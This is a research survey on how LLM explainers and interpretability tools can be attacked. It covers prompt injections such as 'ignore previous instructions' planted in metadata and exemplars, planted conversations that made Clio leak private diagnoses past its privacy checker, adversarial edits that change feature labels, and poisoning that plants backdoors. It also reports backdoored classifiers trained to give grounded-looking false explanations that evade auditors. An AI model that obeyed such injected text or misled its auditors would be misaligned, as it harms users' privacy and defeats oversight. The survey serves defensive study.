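*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini as explainers that describe another system while it runs. The system, a statistical controller rather than a language model, tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. It keeps an explicit estimate of demand that the researchers could read at any moment. At each hourly step, the explainer received the old estimate, the new reading, the updated estimate, a forecast and the controller's action, and had to explain the action in one sentence.

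Each reading also came with a short text field naming its source. Raval and colleagues wrote five standard kinds of injection into that field.

| Injection in the metadata field | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration (repeat earlier parts of the prompt) | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Role-play (adopt another persona) | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| JSON poisoning (imitate the prompt's data fields) | Failed | Failed | Failed |
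| Direct override (follow a new order) | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Ignore previous instructions | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |

The paper gives no trial counts for these cells. It describes a success as a majority of attempts in one place but lists one trial per cell in another. A heatmap of the results also disagrees with the matrix on some cells. Raval and colleagues call the matrix a qualitative survey. The matrix is decent evidence that text in a metadata field can steer an explainer, but it can't be used to rank the three providers.

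Exfiltration worked on all three, but it would be of little use against feature labels, because a label that repeated part of the researchers' prompt would be useless to them but would not falsely reassure them. Persona changes and direct orders would matter more, because they could make the explainer report a pattern the attacker chose.

Some feature explainers also receive metadata, which can change a label even if it contains no instruction. EleutherAI describes a feature that Llama 3 70B at first explained as active on assorted function words and punctuation. When given the output words that the feature promotes, which were all female pronouns, the model revised its explanation to fit. The metadata was correct and improved the explanation, but an altered list could presumably make the label less accurate.

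Raval and colleagues also tested how explainers respond to false readings. They added 600 megawatts to every reading for ten steps, which moved the controller's estimate by up to 490 megawatts, or about 0.9 percent of grid capacity. None of the 30 explanations from this period flagged a problem. In one, GPT-4o described the inflated reading as a routine rise in demand.

This result is less damning than it sounds because the error was small. The false reading in the GPT-4o example was 480 megawatts above the forecast, and the controller's estimates were off by about 403 megawatts on average even without tampering. The explainer also saw only one step at a time, so it could not notice a run of high readings. Raval and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one size of error and did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it. The test still resembles the poker example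 because the explainer faithfully described distorted evidence.

Raval and colleagues also asked the explainers to explain wrong actions. For each provider, they picked 20 cases in which the controller moved generation in the opposite direction to the next change in demand, even though its own planner had rated an action in the correct direction more highly. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases (80 percent), and Gemini did so in 19 (95 percent). These rates are imprecise because the samples are small. For 16 of 20, the 95 percent confidence interval is 58 to 92 percent.

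The prompt probably accounts for part of the result. It asked why the controller had chosen the action, presented the choice as deliberate, and told the explainer to focus on practical implications instead of the math. Raval and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper bounds, and they concede that a model that justifies an action on request is just following instructions. They have not tested a neutral version of the prompt. They also have no record of exactly how they selected the 20 cases, which all came from a period of about eight days.

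For feature labels, this caveat matters as much as the result, because labeling prompts have the same slant. They instruct the explainer to describe the pattern in the exemplars, which assumes there is a genuine pattern to find, and they don't include a question about whether the passages look planted.

### Summaries of many conversations

The closest match to feature labeling is Clio, a system Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot while keeping individual conversations private. A small model condenses each conversation, software groups similar ones into clusters, and a larger model gives each cluster a short title and a two-sentence summary. The larger model receives a sample of the cluster and, for contrast, some conversations from other clusters, much as a feature explainer receives active and inactive passages.

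Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio to see whether it would reveal private information. In each run, they added one invented medical conversation, the target, to 1,000 real ones, along with 49 planted conversations about a similar patient, meant to land in the target's cluster. Clio discards small clusters, and with a minimum size of 50 it would keep this one only if the target joined it. The planted text contained instructions for Clio's small model to leave the wording intact and for its larger model to put the target's details into the summary.

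The attacker knew each invented patient's age, gender and five symptoms, and wanted to learn the disease. Out of 100 targeted patients, the summaries revealed the disease for 77 when Clio ran on Qwen models, 37 on Gemma, 23 on LLaMA and 26 on Claude. The model that Clio uses to check summaries for privacy violations flagged none of the 163 summaries that leaked a disease. In a stealthier version of the attack, the summaries read like an ordinary research request. This closely resembles tricking an explainer into giving a reassuring label, because the attacker chose harmless-looking words for another model's description of a group of texts.

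The Claude version used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the summarizer, so the weakness is not limited to models from 2023. The instructions also survived a rewrite by the small model. But the attacker had written 49 of the 50 conversations in the cluster, and each had room for long instructions. The equivalent in a labeling pipeline would be an attacker who supplies nearly all forty exemplars, which is feasible only if the pipeline selects the examples with the strongest activations. Annamalai and colleagues did not test whether one planted conversation among 50 genuine ones would be enough.

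Selection was an obstacle for them as well. When they increased the number of conversations from 1,000 to 100,000, the success rate on Claude models fell from 26 to 2 percent, because the planted conversations were less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target.

### Why models obey text they receive as data

A chat model reads a single stream of tokens. Tags divide the stream into roles, such as the developer's system prompt, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning, and tool output, including any web pages the model fetches. Developers intend the model to follow users' instructions but treat tool output only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the tags do not achieve this, because models judge where text comes from largely by how it sounds. They call this error *role confusion*.

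To measure it, they took ordinary web text and wrapped identical passages in the tags for each role. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a token's activation $h_t$ which tags surrounded it. Because the words were the same every time, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. Its estimate for the user role is the token's *Userness*:

$$U_t = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

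Ye and colleagues next put real user messages inside tool tags. Userness stayed between 76 and 88 percent in four open models, though it should have dropped to almost nothing if the models relied on the tags.

Userness also predicts obedience. The researchers hid one fixed command in web pages, using 212 different wrappers, and had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, summarize the pages. Some wrappers simply declared that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 percent in the group with the highest. For a wrapper that presents the command as tool output, their regression gives the probability of success $p$ as

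$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 - 0.64 + 6.01\,U$$

where $U$ is the average Userness of the command. With $U = 0.1$, the right-hand side is about −2.2 and $p$ is 10 percent. With $U = 0.5$, it is about 0.2 and $p$ is 55 percent.

This account fits the older results on graders. GPT-4 resisted a request that read like part of the joke but followed text that looked like the start of the next task, which a user would normally supply.

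It is harder to establish whether role confusion causes the obedience or only accompanies it. Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), found effects on gpt-oss-20b that went the same way as the main results, then tried to change the model's internal representation of role directly. Pushing activations along the probe's direction hardly affected the success rate. Neither did pushing them along a direction chosen for its link to compliance, so the method may have been too weak. Replacing the model's whole internal representation of the injected text cut the success rate from 75 to 25 percent, but a random change of the same size did as much. A member of the original team replied that the probe was meant for measurement, not intervention. On this view, the causal evidence comes from the experiment with the fixed command, where only the wrapper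 varied. The dispute matters a good deal for anyone designing a defense, but a correlation is enough for guessing which exemplars an explainer would obey.

### Whether exemplars would cause the same confusion

Planted instructions can be harder to distinguish from real ones in exemplars than in web pages. A web page normally reaches an agent inside tool tags, which mark it as outside material. If a labeling pipeline sends its exemplars in the same user message as its instructions, the tags mark the planted text as coming from the user, so even a model that read tags perfectly could not use them to tell the two apart.

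Short exemplars make the attack harder. Ye and colleagues found that when injected text imitated a model's reasoning, the model's confusion began low and grew over the following tokens. A 32-token exemplar leaves few tokens for that growth. The exemplars in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* contain the token on which the feature is active and up to 32 tokens before it, so an instruction placed after that token never reaches the explainer. An attacker would need to fit the whole instruction into the preceding tokens.

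Keeping passages short does not fully protect an explainer. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes phrases of as few as four words that made older graders such as GPT-3.5 give top marks to any text. Those phrases only had to raise a score, whereas an instruction to an explainer must also convey what the false label should be. Some explainers also read whole documents, as in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). An attacker who fills many of the forty places can also repeat the instruction many times. Ye and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that confusion builds up over long exposure to such text.

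Exemplars also tend to begin and end in the middle of a sentence, which may not help the defender. When Ye and colleagues rewrote clipped, note-like injections as normal prose, the success rate on gpt-oss-20b fell from 61 to 26 percent, so the broken syntax had strengthened the attack. This finding probably does not carry over to exemplars, because the clipped injections resembled the way that model writes its reasoning, and a passage cut at an arbitrary token does not.

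The activation marks and values should make a model less likely to obey an instruction in the text. Among the 212 wrappers, those that presented the command as a tool result or an entry in a data structure produced some of the lowest Userness. A numbered example followed by activation strengths looks more like those than like a message from a user. The 2023 format, which EleutherAI describes as one token per line with its activation beside it, might disguise an instruction quite well. If the role confusion account is right, the move to running text made exemplars easier to attack because it keeps the instruction readable, though nobody appears to have compared the two formats under attack.

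Recent models resist plain injections fairly well, partly because developers train them to. When Ye and colleagues hid a fake user command in a web page, it succeeded 0 to 2 percent of the time on every model they tried except gpt-oss-20b, where it reached 26 percent. Adding a passage that imitated the model's own reasoning raised the success rate to between 56 and 70 percent on every model. A 32-token exemplar could hardly hold both a command and imitated reasoning, so short exemplars mostly limit an attacker to plain injections.

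However, the figure of 0 to 2 percent should not be applied to feature labels. The command in that experiment was to upload a file of secrets, which is a familiar attack. Ye and colleagues argue that models resist mainly by recognizing such patterns rather than by correctly perceiving who is speaking. An instruction to describe a passage as a text about money matches no well-known attack and is not dangerous. If they are right, an explainer is more likely to obey that instruction than an agent is to upload the file.

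## Experiments that alter the examples a feature is tested on

An attacker can also make a label false without planting an instruction, by changing the examples so that the feature responds to the wrong ones. The explainer can then describe those examples accurately and still mislead the auditor. Researchers have tried this on real interpretability tools, but most of those tools label parts of image models and contain no large language model. The closest experiment on text, by Li and colleagues, measured which SAE features were active but produced no labels.

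### How two image tools label a neuron

Srivastava and colleagues attacked Network Dissection and MILAN, which both describe neurons in image classifiers. A neuron in these networks is a filter that scans the whole picture, so its activation is a map of where in the picture it responds. Both tools run the probing images through the network and keep the regions with the strongest response. For Network Dissection, these are the top 0.5 percent of the neuron's values across the dataset. If $A_i(x)$ is the map for neuron $i$, enlarged to the size of image $x$, and $T_i$ is the cutoff, the region is

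$$M_i(x) = \{\text{pixels of } x \text{ where } A_i(x) \ge T_i\}$$

The tools differ in how they turn regions into words. Network Dissection uses images in which people, or another model, have outlined the objects, materials, colors and so on. It compares the neuron's regions with the outlined regions $L_c(x)$ for each concept $c$ and picks the concept with the highest *intersection over union* (IoU):

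$$\text{IoU}_i(c) = \frac{\sum_x |M_i(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_i(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

An IoU of 1 means the regions coincide everywhere, and 0 means they never overlap.

MILAN takes only the set $E_i$ of images on which the neuron is most active, and searches for the description $c$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(c \mid E_i) - \log p(c)$$

The left-hand term measures how well the description suits these images. Subtracting the right-hand term penalizes descriptions that people would use for almost any neuron. Small neural networks estimate both terms. MILAN resembles an LLM explainer more closely, because it receives the strongest exemplars and writes free text about them.

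### Random noise

Before designing an attack, Srivastava and colleagues added random noise to the probing images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, leaves the images looking unchanged. This noise still changed 28.7 percent of MILAN's descriptions and 6.1 percent of Network Dissection's labels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 network trained to recognize scenes. At a standard deviation of 0.05, the figures were 41.8 and 17.6 percent. Labels in earlier layers were more stable.

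Some of MILAN's changes were probably rewordings. Srivastava and colleagues counted a description as changed if a language model measured its similarity to the original as 0.642 or lower. They chose this cutoff by judging 500 pairs by hand, so that it made as many errors in one direction as in the other. Under this rule, a later change from "plants" to "green grass" counted as a success. Network Dissection chooses from a fixed list of concepts, so its lower figure is easier to interpret.

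### From buses to beds

The designed attack makes a neuron respond less to its true concept and more to another one. Suppose Network Dissection has labeled a neuron $c^*$ and the attacker would prefer $t$. Let $\bar A_{i,c}(x)$ be the neuron's average activation over the pixels of image $x$ that belong to concept $c$. For each image it alters, the attack looks for a small change $\delta$ that minimizes

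$$\bar A_{i,c^*}(x+\delta) - \bar A_{i,t}(x+\delta) \qquad \text{with every entry of } \delta \text{ between } -\epsilon \text{ and } \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 2/255$, each color value in a pixel changes by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The search requires the network's weights but not the formula that the tool uses to compare regions with concepts.

In the main example, Network Dissection had labeled a neuron "bus" with an IoU of 0.15. Srivastava and colleagues altered 2,532 of the 63,296 probing images, or 4 percent. At $\epsilon = 2/255$, the IoU for "bus" fell to 0.10. At 3/255, the label changed to "bed" with an IoU of 0.17. The false label scored higher than the true one had, so someone using the score to find doubtful labels would have had no reason to check this neuron. The same attack on 800 of 36,500 images changed MILAN's description from buses to beds.

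Larger tests of Network Dissection used VGG16 and ResNet-50, which classifies objects. The table shows the percentage of attacked neurons whose label changed at all, and the percentage whose label changed to the attacker's chosen label.

| Network and layer | Any other label, $\epsilon$ = 2/255 | Any other label, 4/255 | Any other label, 6/255 | Chosen label, 2/255 | Chosen label, 4/255 | Chosen label, 6/255 |
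|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, early | 47.7 | 52.3 | 54.6 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| VGG16, last convolutional | 70.6 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 7.8 | 49.0 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-50, early | 16.3 | 76.3 | 87.5 | 9.7 | 21.0 | 32.3 |
| ResNet-50, late | 79.4 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 2.7 | 23.0 | 32.4 |

The paper summarizes this as changing over 80 percent of neuron labels by altering less than 10 percent of the images. The attack optimizes the images for one neuron at a time, so the 80 percent is a success rate over many separate attacks, and no single altered dataset mislabeled 80 percent of the network. The samples also look small, since the rates for the last layer of VGG16 all match whole numbers out of 51.

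A developer who wants a reassuring label needs something between the two kinds of success in the table. A random new label might be as alarming as the old one, but the new label does not have to be "bed", because any of hundreds of harmless concepts would work.

In the paper's scenario, the auditor has to accept the developer's images and would see no signs of tampering in them. Measuring the network's accuracy on those images would not help much either, since the attack on the bus neuron lowered accuracy by less than 2 percent. If the developer had used a public dataset, an auditor could compare the files with a trusted copy. The attack is most dangerous when the developer supplies images that nobody else has.

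Two defenses did little to stop the attack. When it had to use regions from the tool's normal output instead of the outlined regions, it still changed 46 percent of the labels in VGG16's last convolutional layer at $\epsilon = 6/255$. Srivastava and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained to withstand altered images, and the success rate in one layer fell only from 98.6 to 88 percent at the same $\epsilon$.

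The attack succeeded on every label for an object, part, scene or material, but less often on labels for textures and colors. In the paper's hypothetical scenario, an auditor looks for neurons that respond to skin color, which may be one of the harder labels for the developer to change. Srivastava and colleagues did not test that case.

*Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* modifies the network rather than the examples, while preserving the network's accuracy.

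### Why repeated sampling does not expose the change

A natural test for an unreliable label is to repeat the procedure on different samples of images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, two of whom had worked on the attack, show how much protection this gives against bad luck. They resample the probing images 100 times, label the neuron each time, and report the set of concepts that keep coming up. They also prove limits on the error from sampling. If the score is simply the share of images on which the neuron and the concept agree, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the measured score of every concept in a list of $|C|$ is within

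$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of its true value, where $n$ is the number of images.

With 63,296 images, 1,190 concepts and $\alpha = 0.05$, this comes to about 0.9 percentage points. But the bus attack altered 4 percent of the images, which can move such a score by up to 4 points. The guarantee does not cover this, because it assumes that the images are an honest random sample. Resampling the altered dataset would not expose the attack either. Each new sample would contain about 4 percent altered images, so "bed" would keep scoring highest and the label would look stable.

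### Choosing examples without altering them

A developer may be able to change a feature's label without editing any images, simply by choosing a different dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier with two respected public datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. Sixty of the neurons received very different labels. One was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The datasets differ in content, with dogs appearing in 12 percent of Pascal's images but only 0.5 percent of ADE20k's. The concept assigned using one dataset usually scored below the tool's threshold on the other, though some of these neurons may still respond to several concepts, with each dataset revealing a different one.

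Changing the dataset altered nearly half the labels without any attack. This may be the more worrying result for an auditor, because a developer could pick the more flattering of two public datasets and defend the choice as convenient, whereas an altered file is evidence of tampering if anyone finds it.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a similar problem in BERT, an early language model, where some neurons seem to encode one simple concept but actually encode something far more complex. The paper distinguishes directions that track a concept within one dataset from those that track it across all datasets. An explainer that sees exemplars from only one corpus can't determine which kind it is describing.

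### Altered examples of a concept

Some tools start from a concept and ask whether a model uses it. *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors* (TCAV) needs a few dozen pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and some random pictures for contrast. It trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two groups, which gives a direction $v$ that points toward "stripes". It then measures how far a small step in this direction raises the model's confidence in a class, such as zebra:

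$$S(x) = \nabla h_{\text{zebra}}(a(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation for picture $x$, and $h_{\text{zebra}}$ is the part of the network from that layer to the zebra output. A high average over many zebra pictures suggests that stripes matter to the classification.

Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, altered the concept pictures by at most 8/255 per pixel. Their attack moves the activation of each striped picture toward the average activation of unrelated pictures, so $v$ no longer points toward stripes. With clean pictures, the zebra score for stripes was between 0.66 and 0.90 in four layers of an image classifier. Attacks aimed at the layer being scored lowered it to between 0.29 and 0.42. Random noise had a much smaller effect in three of the layers, but lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.62 in the fourth. They also moved the activations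 of corgi pictures toward the average for honeycomb patterns, and TCAV then rated corgis as important for recognizing honeycomb.

The altered pictures also disrupted faceted feature visualization, which generates an image that strongly activates a neuron while steering the image toward a chosen concept. Brown and Kvinge measured how different two sets of generated images looked. Two runs with clean concept pictures differed by 0.26, but runs with attacked pictures differed from the clean ones by 1.39 and 1.34. The attack works on both tools because both train a linear classifier on the same kind of examples.

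Pictures altered using one network also lowered the zebra scores in two others of quite different design, in every layer tested except one. This is more worrying for closed models than the text results, where edits lost much of their effect on a second model.

Neither tool writes labels, but auditors of language models also use examples of a concept to choose features, as Anthropic did with its matched texts for Claude Mythos Preview. Someone who could alter those texts might keep the auditors from choosing a relevant feature, even if its label was accurate. An outsider is unlikely to have that access. The danger would be greater if many labs used the same public set of texts to find features for deception, since Brown and Kvinge point out that a small, widely reused set of examples is a single point of failure.

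### One-token edits and SAE features

Li and colleagues extended this kind of attack to language models. They tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with an SAE of about 131,000 features. They used 100 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence about art or the humanities and one about science or technology, and 300 pairs of news headlines on different topics.

There were four attack settings. An attack targeted either the whole set of most active features or a single feature, and either pushed the features toward those of the paired text or simply disrupted them. In each setting, the attack either added text at the end or replaced one token. The added text was one token long, except in attacks that pushed the whole set toward the paired text, which added three tokens. The table shows the results for the sentence pairs, in percent.

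| Attack | Llama, added | Llama, replaced | Gemma, added | Gemma, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set, disrupt: top features lost | 89.1 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 79.8 |
| Whole set, toward paired text: relative rise in shared features | 74.5 | 29.2 | 68.8 | 31.9 |
| One feature, disrupt: least active feature switched on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One feature, disrupt: most active feature switched off | 22.9 | 34.3 | 30.5 | 32.6 |
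| One feature, toward paired text: switched on | 55.9 | 59.2 | 63.0 | 61.3 |
| One feature, toward paired text: switched off | 91.4 | 86.4 | 82.3 | 84.8 |

In the disruptive attack on the whole set, a single added token displaced most of the features that had been most active. Making the top features match those of the paired text was harder. For Llama, the share of top features the two sentences had in common rose from about 32 to 57 percent, which is the 74.5 percent relative increase in the table. The zeros probably reflect "dead" features, which no input activates.

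The high success rates for switching a feature off apply to features that were active on the original text and least active on the paired one. When the attack targeted the most active features, it succeeded only 23 to 34 percent of the time. Labeling pipelines that favor the strongest passages rely on strong activations like these, so a developer trying to hide a feature should expect to fail more often than the 90 percent success rate implies.

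Li and colleagues conclude that the edits barely affect the target model. This is possible because an SAE feature depends on only one direction in the activation. In a hypothetical case, the activation has length 100, the feature's value is 2, and its encoder weights have length 1. A shift of length 2 against the feature's direction then switches it off, but moves the activation by only 2 percent of its length.

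However, they checked only what the model wrote. Each target model summarized the text before and after the edit, and another model judged whether the topic had changed. It judged the topic unchanged in 93 to 100 percent of the sampled attacks. In one exception, Gemma summarized a sentence about a statue of a civil rights activist as being about geometry after the attack added a few stray words. Gemma had misread the text too, so the SAE may have been reporting Gemma's state correctly.

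### Which results apply to explainers that read text

The attack changed the label from buses to beds without fooling the part of the tool that chooses the words. The altered pictures still showed beds, and the neuron did respond to them. A text attack of the same design would raise a deception feature's activation on passages about poker and lower it on passages about fraud. The explainer would then receive forty genuine poker passages and label them correctly. Li and colleagues did not rerun a labeling pipeline on their edited texts, so whether the label would change is untested.

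Changes to text are harder to hide than changes to images. The edits that worked often inserted a fragment of computer code or a word from another language into an ordinary sentence. Human reviewers may never see these insertions, but the explainer processes every exemplar. If all forty passages contained stray code, a good explainer might well report the code as the pattern, and the attacker would get a strange label instead of a reassuring one.

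Exemplar selection also changes which edits are useful. A pipeline usually ranks a passage by its most active token, so an edit can get a passage selected by strongly activating the feature on one token, but must suppress every active token to keep a passage out. Li and colleagues describe a Neuronpedia feature that responds to words such as "hurled" and "fled". It was active on three words in one sentence, and they used a different edit to switch it off at each. In their tests, switching features off was easier than switching them on, but the reverse could be true in a labeling pipeline.

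Both kinds of attack need access to a model's weights. For text, the search is slow but feasible. One of the harder searches, on a longer sentence, took about ten minutes on a single high-end GPU, so altering forty passages at that rate would take under seven hours. A developer who supplies the probing corpus could easily spend that long on one embarrassing feature. An outsider could too, but would still have to get the passages into the corpus and make them rank above natural text.

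## Experiments that plant data in the target model's training

An auditor who distrusts a set of exemplars can run the target model on another corpus and have the feature labeled again. That may not help if someone planted data in the target model's training, because the data could have changed the feature itself. For example, planted text might teach a model to represent lying to a customer much as it represents bluffing at cards, so that one feature is active on both. If the new corpus contains plenty of poker and few lies to customers, a representative sample of exemplars would still be mostly about poker, and the explainer would again label the feature "bluffing in card games".

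An attack like this works only if the model learns from the planted data, the learning changes the internal representations that explainers read, and the explainer describes the changed representations wrongly. Researchers have shown many times that models learn from planted data, although without using interpretability tools. They have some evidence that this changes internal representations, and almost none that explainers then describe them wrongly.

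### How many planted documents a model needs

Earlier experiments usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which is a very large amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of planted documents matters more than their share. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, generally giving larger models proportionally more ordinary text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each training set.

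The documents were meant to teach the model a simple backdoor, which was to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the rise in perplexity, or how unpredictable the model's output is, and counted a rise above 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

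Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behavior. The experiments also did not include the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A smaller test used a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened that effect.

The number of poisoned examples needed can also vary between settings. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how much planted text harmed a model's predictions on clean text, and found that sensitivity depended on both model size and how far training had progressed. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. However, this was in fine-tuning, where a finished model gets a short round of extra training.

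Two newer studies tested whether planted behavior survives the training that turns a model into an assistant, and they found opposing results. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in 0.1 percent of the initial training data and then trained the models further on clean data only. When the cue was an ordinary part of the user's request, the planted behavior appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 13 percent of test prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52 percent at 1.7 billion and 93 percent at 4 billion. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard capability tests. In a single training run with a rarer cue and only 2,500 planted documents, the rate for the largest model was 1.4 percent.

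Graf and colleagues planted opinions, such as a preference for one aircraft maker over its rival, in 0.001 to 0.1 percent of the training tokens. The models picked up the preference at every size from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while those with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15 percent.

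The difference may come from what each team planted. Later training on clean data that never contains the cue does little to remove the model's response to it, whereas a general preference may conflict with much of what the model learns later. An attacker trying to reshape a deception feature would be changing something the model uses constantly, so the results on opinions, which are less encouraging for the attacker, are probably the better guide.

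Getting enough documents into the training data looks feasible, at least for a simple backdoor. Graf and colleagues estimated an inclusion rate of 0.13 percent for web comments. At that rate, it would take about 190,000 attempts for 250 documents to survive, which they consider within the reach of automated commenting.

### What planted data changes inside a model

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tracked how a model's internal preferences between true and false answers change as it is trained on false claims. They further trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on passages about 52 well-known facts. One fact was that hockey players hit a puck, and the false version replaced the puck with a ball. The passages imitated encyclopedias, news stories, forum posts and other kinds of writing, and the researchers chose what share of them gave the false answer.

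Their measure of a model's "belief" is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers:

$$\Delta LL = \log p(\text{true answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{false answer} \mid \text{question})$$

If a model gives "puck" a probability of 0.6 and "ball" 0.2, the difference between their log probabilities is log 3, or about 1.1. Swapping the probabilities makes it −1.1. Churina and colleagues followed the preference through the network with the *logit lens*, which decodes each layer's activation as though it were the model's final output. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer and the average gap between the two answers' scores in the last layers.

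| Share of passages with the false answer | Models' answers that were false | Score gap in the last layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | about −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | about −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55%, up to 64% | about −7.3 |

The paper's abstract reports a figure of over 55 percent for the whole range from 50 to 100 percent poison, but in the detailed results the figure is that high only at 90 percent poison and above. Most of the damage was in the late layers, roughly 25 to 36 of 36. When Churina and colleagues copied activations from the clean model into the poisoned one, they restored the correct preference in up to 56.8 percent of cases, and copying late-layer activations worked best. This is decent evidence that the planted data changed representations the model uses to answer.

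An explainer that reads a middle layer might therefore miss the change. The logit lens is a poor test of this, though, because a middle layer may hold the false answer in a form that does not yet resemble the output.

Even the lowest of these shares, 10 percent, is far more than an outside attacker controls. It is 100 times the highest share that Graf and colleagues tested, and more than 60,000 times the share of the training data that 250 documents made up for Souly and colleagues' largest model. These comparisons overstate the gap a little, because the training text in *Layer of Truth* contained only passages about the tested facts. A share of 50 percent therefore means that half of what the model read about hockey pucks in that round was false. A developer could arrange that for any subject. An outsider might manage it for an obscure subject, but not for deception, which appears in all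 kinds of text, including novels and court reports.

The planted facts also had side effects that a developer or auditor might notice. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell sharply, but scores on tests of truthfulness and alignment changed little.

A change in preferences is not the same as a change in a labeled feature. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to look for such a feature. They took two small question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully", and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers of each model. Then they compared which features were active in texts containing "playfully", a harmless control word, or neither.

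If an SAE had learned a backdoor feature, the real cue should have changed the active features more in the poisoned model than in the clean one, and the control word should not have. In several layers the active features did overlap less in the poisoned model, but they also overlapped less when the researchers compared only harmless texts. The researchers could not identify a backdoor feature. They caution that SAEs might still be able to learn one, and their test could easily have missed it, because they recorded features only on neutral words such as years and city names and would not have seen a feature active only on the cue word.

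If a backdoor really has no feature of its own, the auditor faces a missing label rather than a false one.

### Whether an explainer would describe the change wrongly

No one appears to have published an experiment that poisons a target model's training data and then checks whether an explainer mislabels the affected features. Researchers have applied SAEs to poisoned models for other purposes. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026), for instance, compares raw activations, SAE features and another type of feature as ways to retrieve the planted training documents, which doesn't require feature labels. Ahlers and colleagues tampered with the SAE itself and left the target model's training unchanged.

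Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planted biases in their target model's training, and the output of the NLA they built mentioned those biases. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody had designed that training to fool an NLA.

The closest test of a deliberately misleading explanation used a similar system, in which a language model classifies text and explains its own answer. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) fine-tuned two open 7-billion-parameter models to classify text by sentiment, topic, question type or toxicity. They planted a backdoor in each, so that a hidden cue in the text made the model give the attacker's chosen answer. The auditor could not see the weights and did not know the cue, but could ask for a short explanation with each answer.

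Their main test, Groundedness Drift, checks whether the explanation is about the text at all:

$$D = 1 - \max(G_{\text{words}},\, G_{\text{clause}})$$

$G_{\text{words}}$ is the share of the explanation's content words that also occur in the text. $G_{\text{clause}}$ is the highest similarity between the explanation and any one clause of the text, with rarer words counting for more. Suppose a review describes a dragging plot and flat jokes, but a backdoored classifier labels it positive and gives "warm and charming" as the explanation. Neither word is in the review, so $D$ is close to 1 and the auditor sends the answer to a person.

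This simple test worked well when the attacker had trained only the answers. Liu and Zou report its accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a text with the cue scores as more suspicious than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance. In 39 of 40 combinations of model, dataset and backdoor, the AUROC was at least 0.94 and no more than 10 percent of attacks got past the auditor. In the other combination, a backdoor in a Qwen classifier of news articles, half of the attacks got past.

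Liu and Zou then trained the Qwen news classifier to give both the attacker's answer and an explanation that looked grounded in the article. They also tried a more demanding test, Unsupported Groundedness, in which the classifier quotes its evidence and then answers again from the quotes alone or from separate parts of the article. The test measures whether the answer stays the same. The table gives the range over four kinds of backdoor.

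| What the attacker trained | Test | AUROC | Attacks that got through | Clean texts the auditor may flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Groundedness Drift | 0.75–0.99 | 1–50% | 5% |
| Answer and explanation | Groundedness Drift | 0.37–0.57 | 69–92% | 10% |
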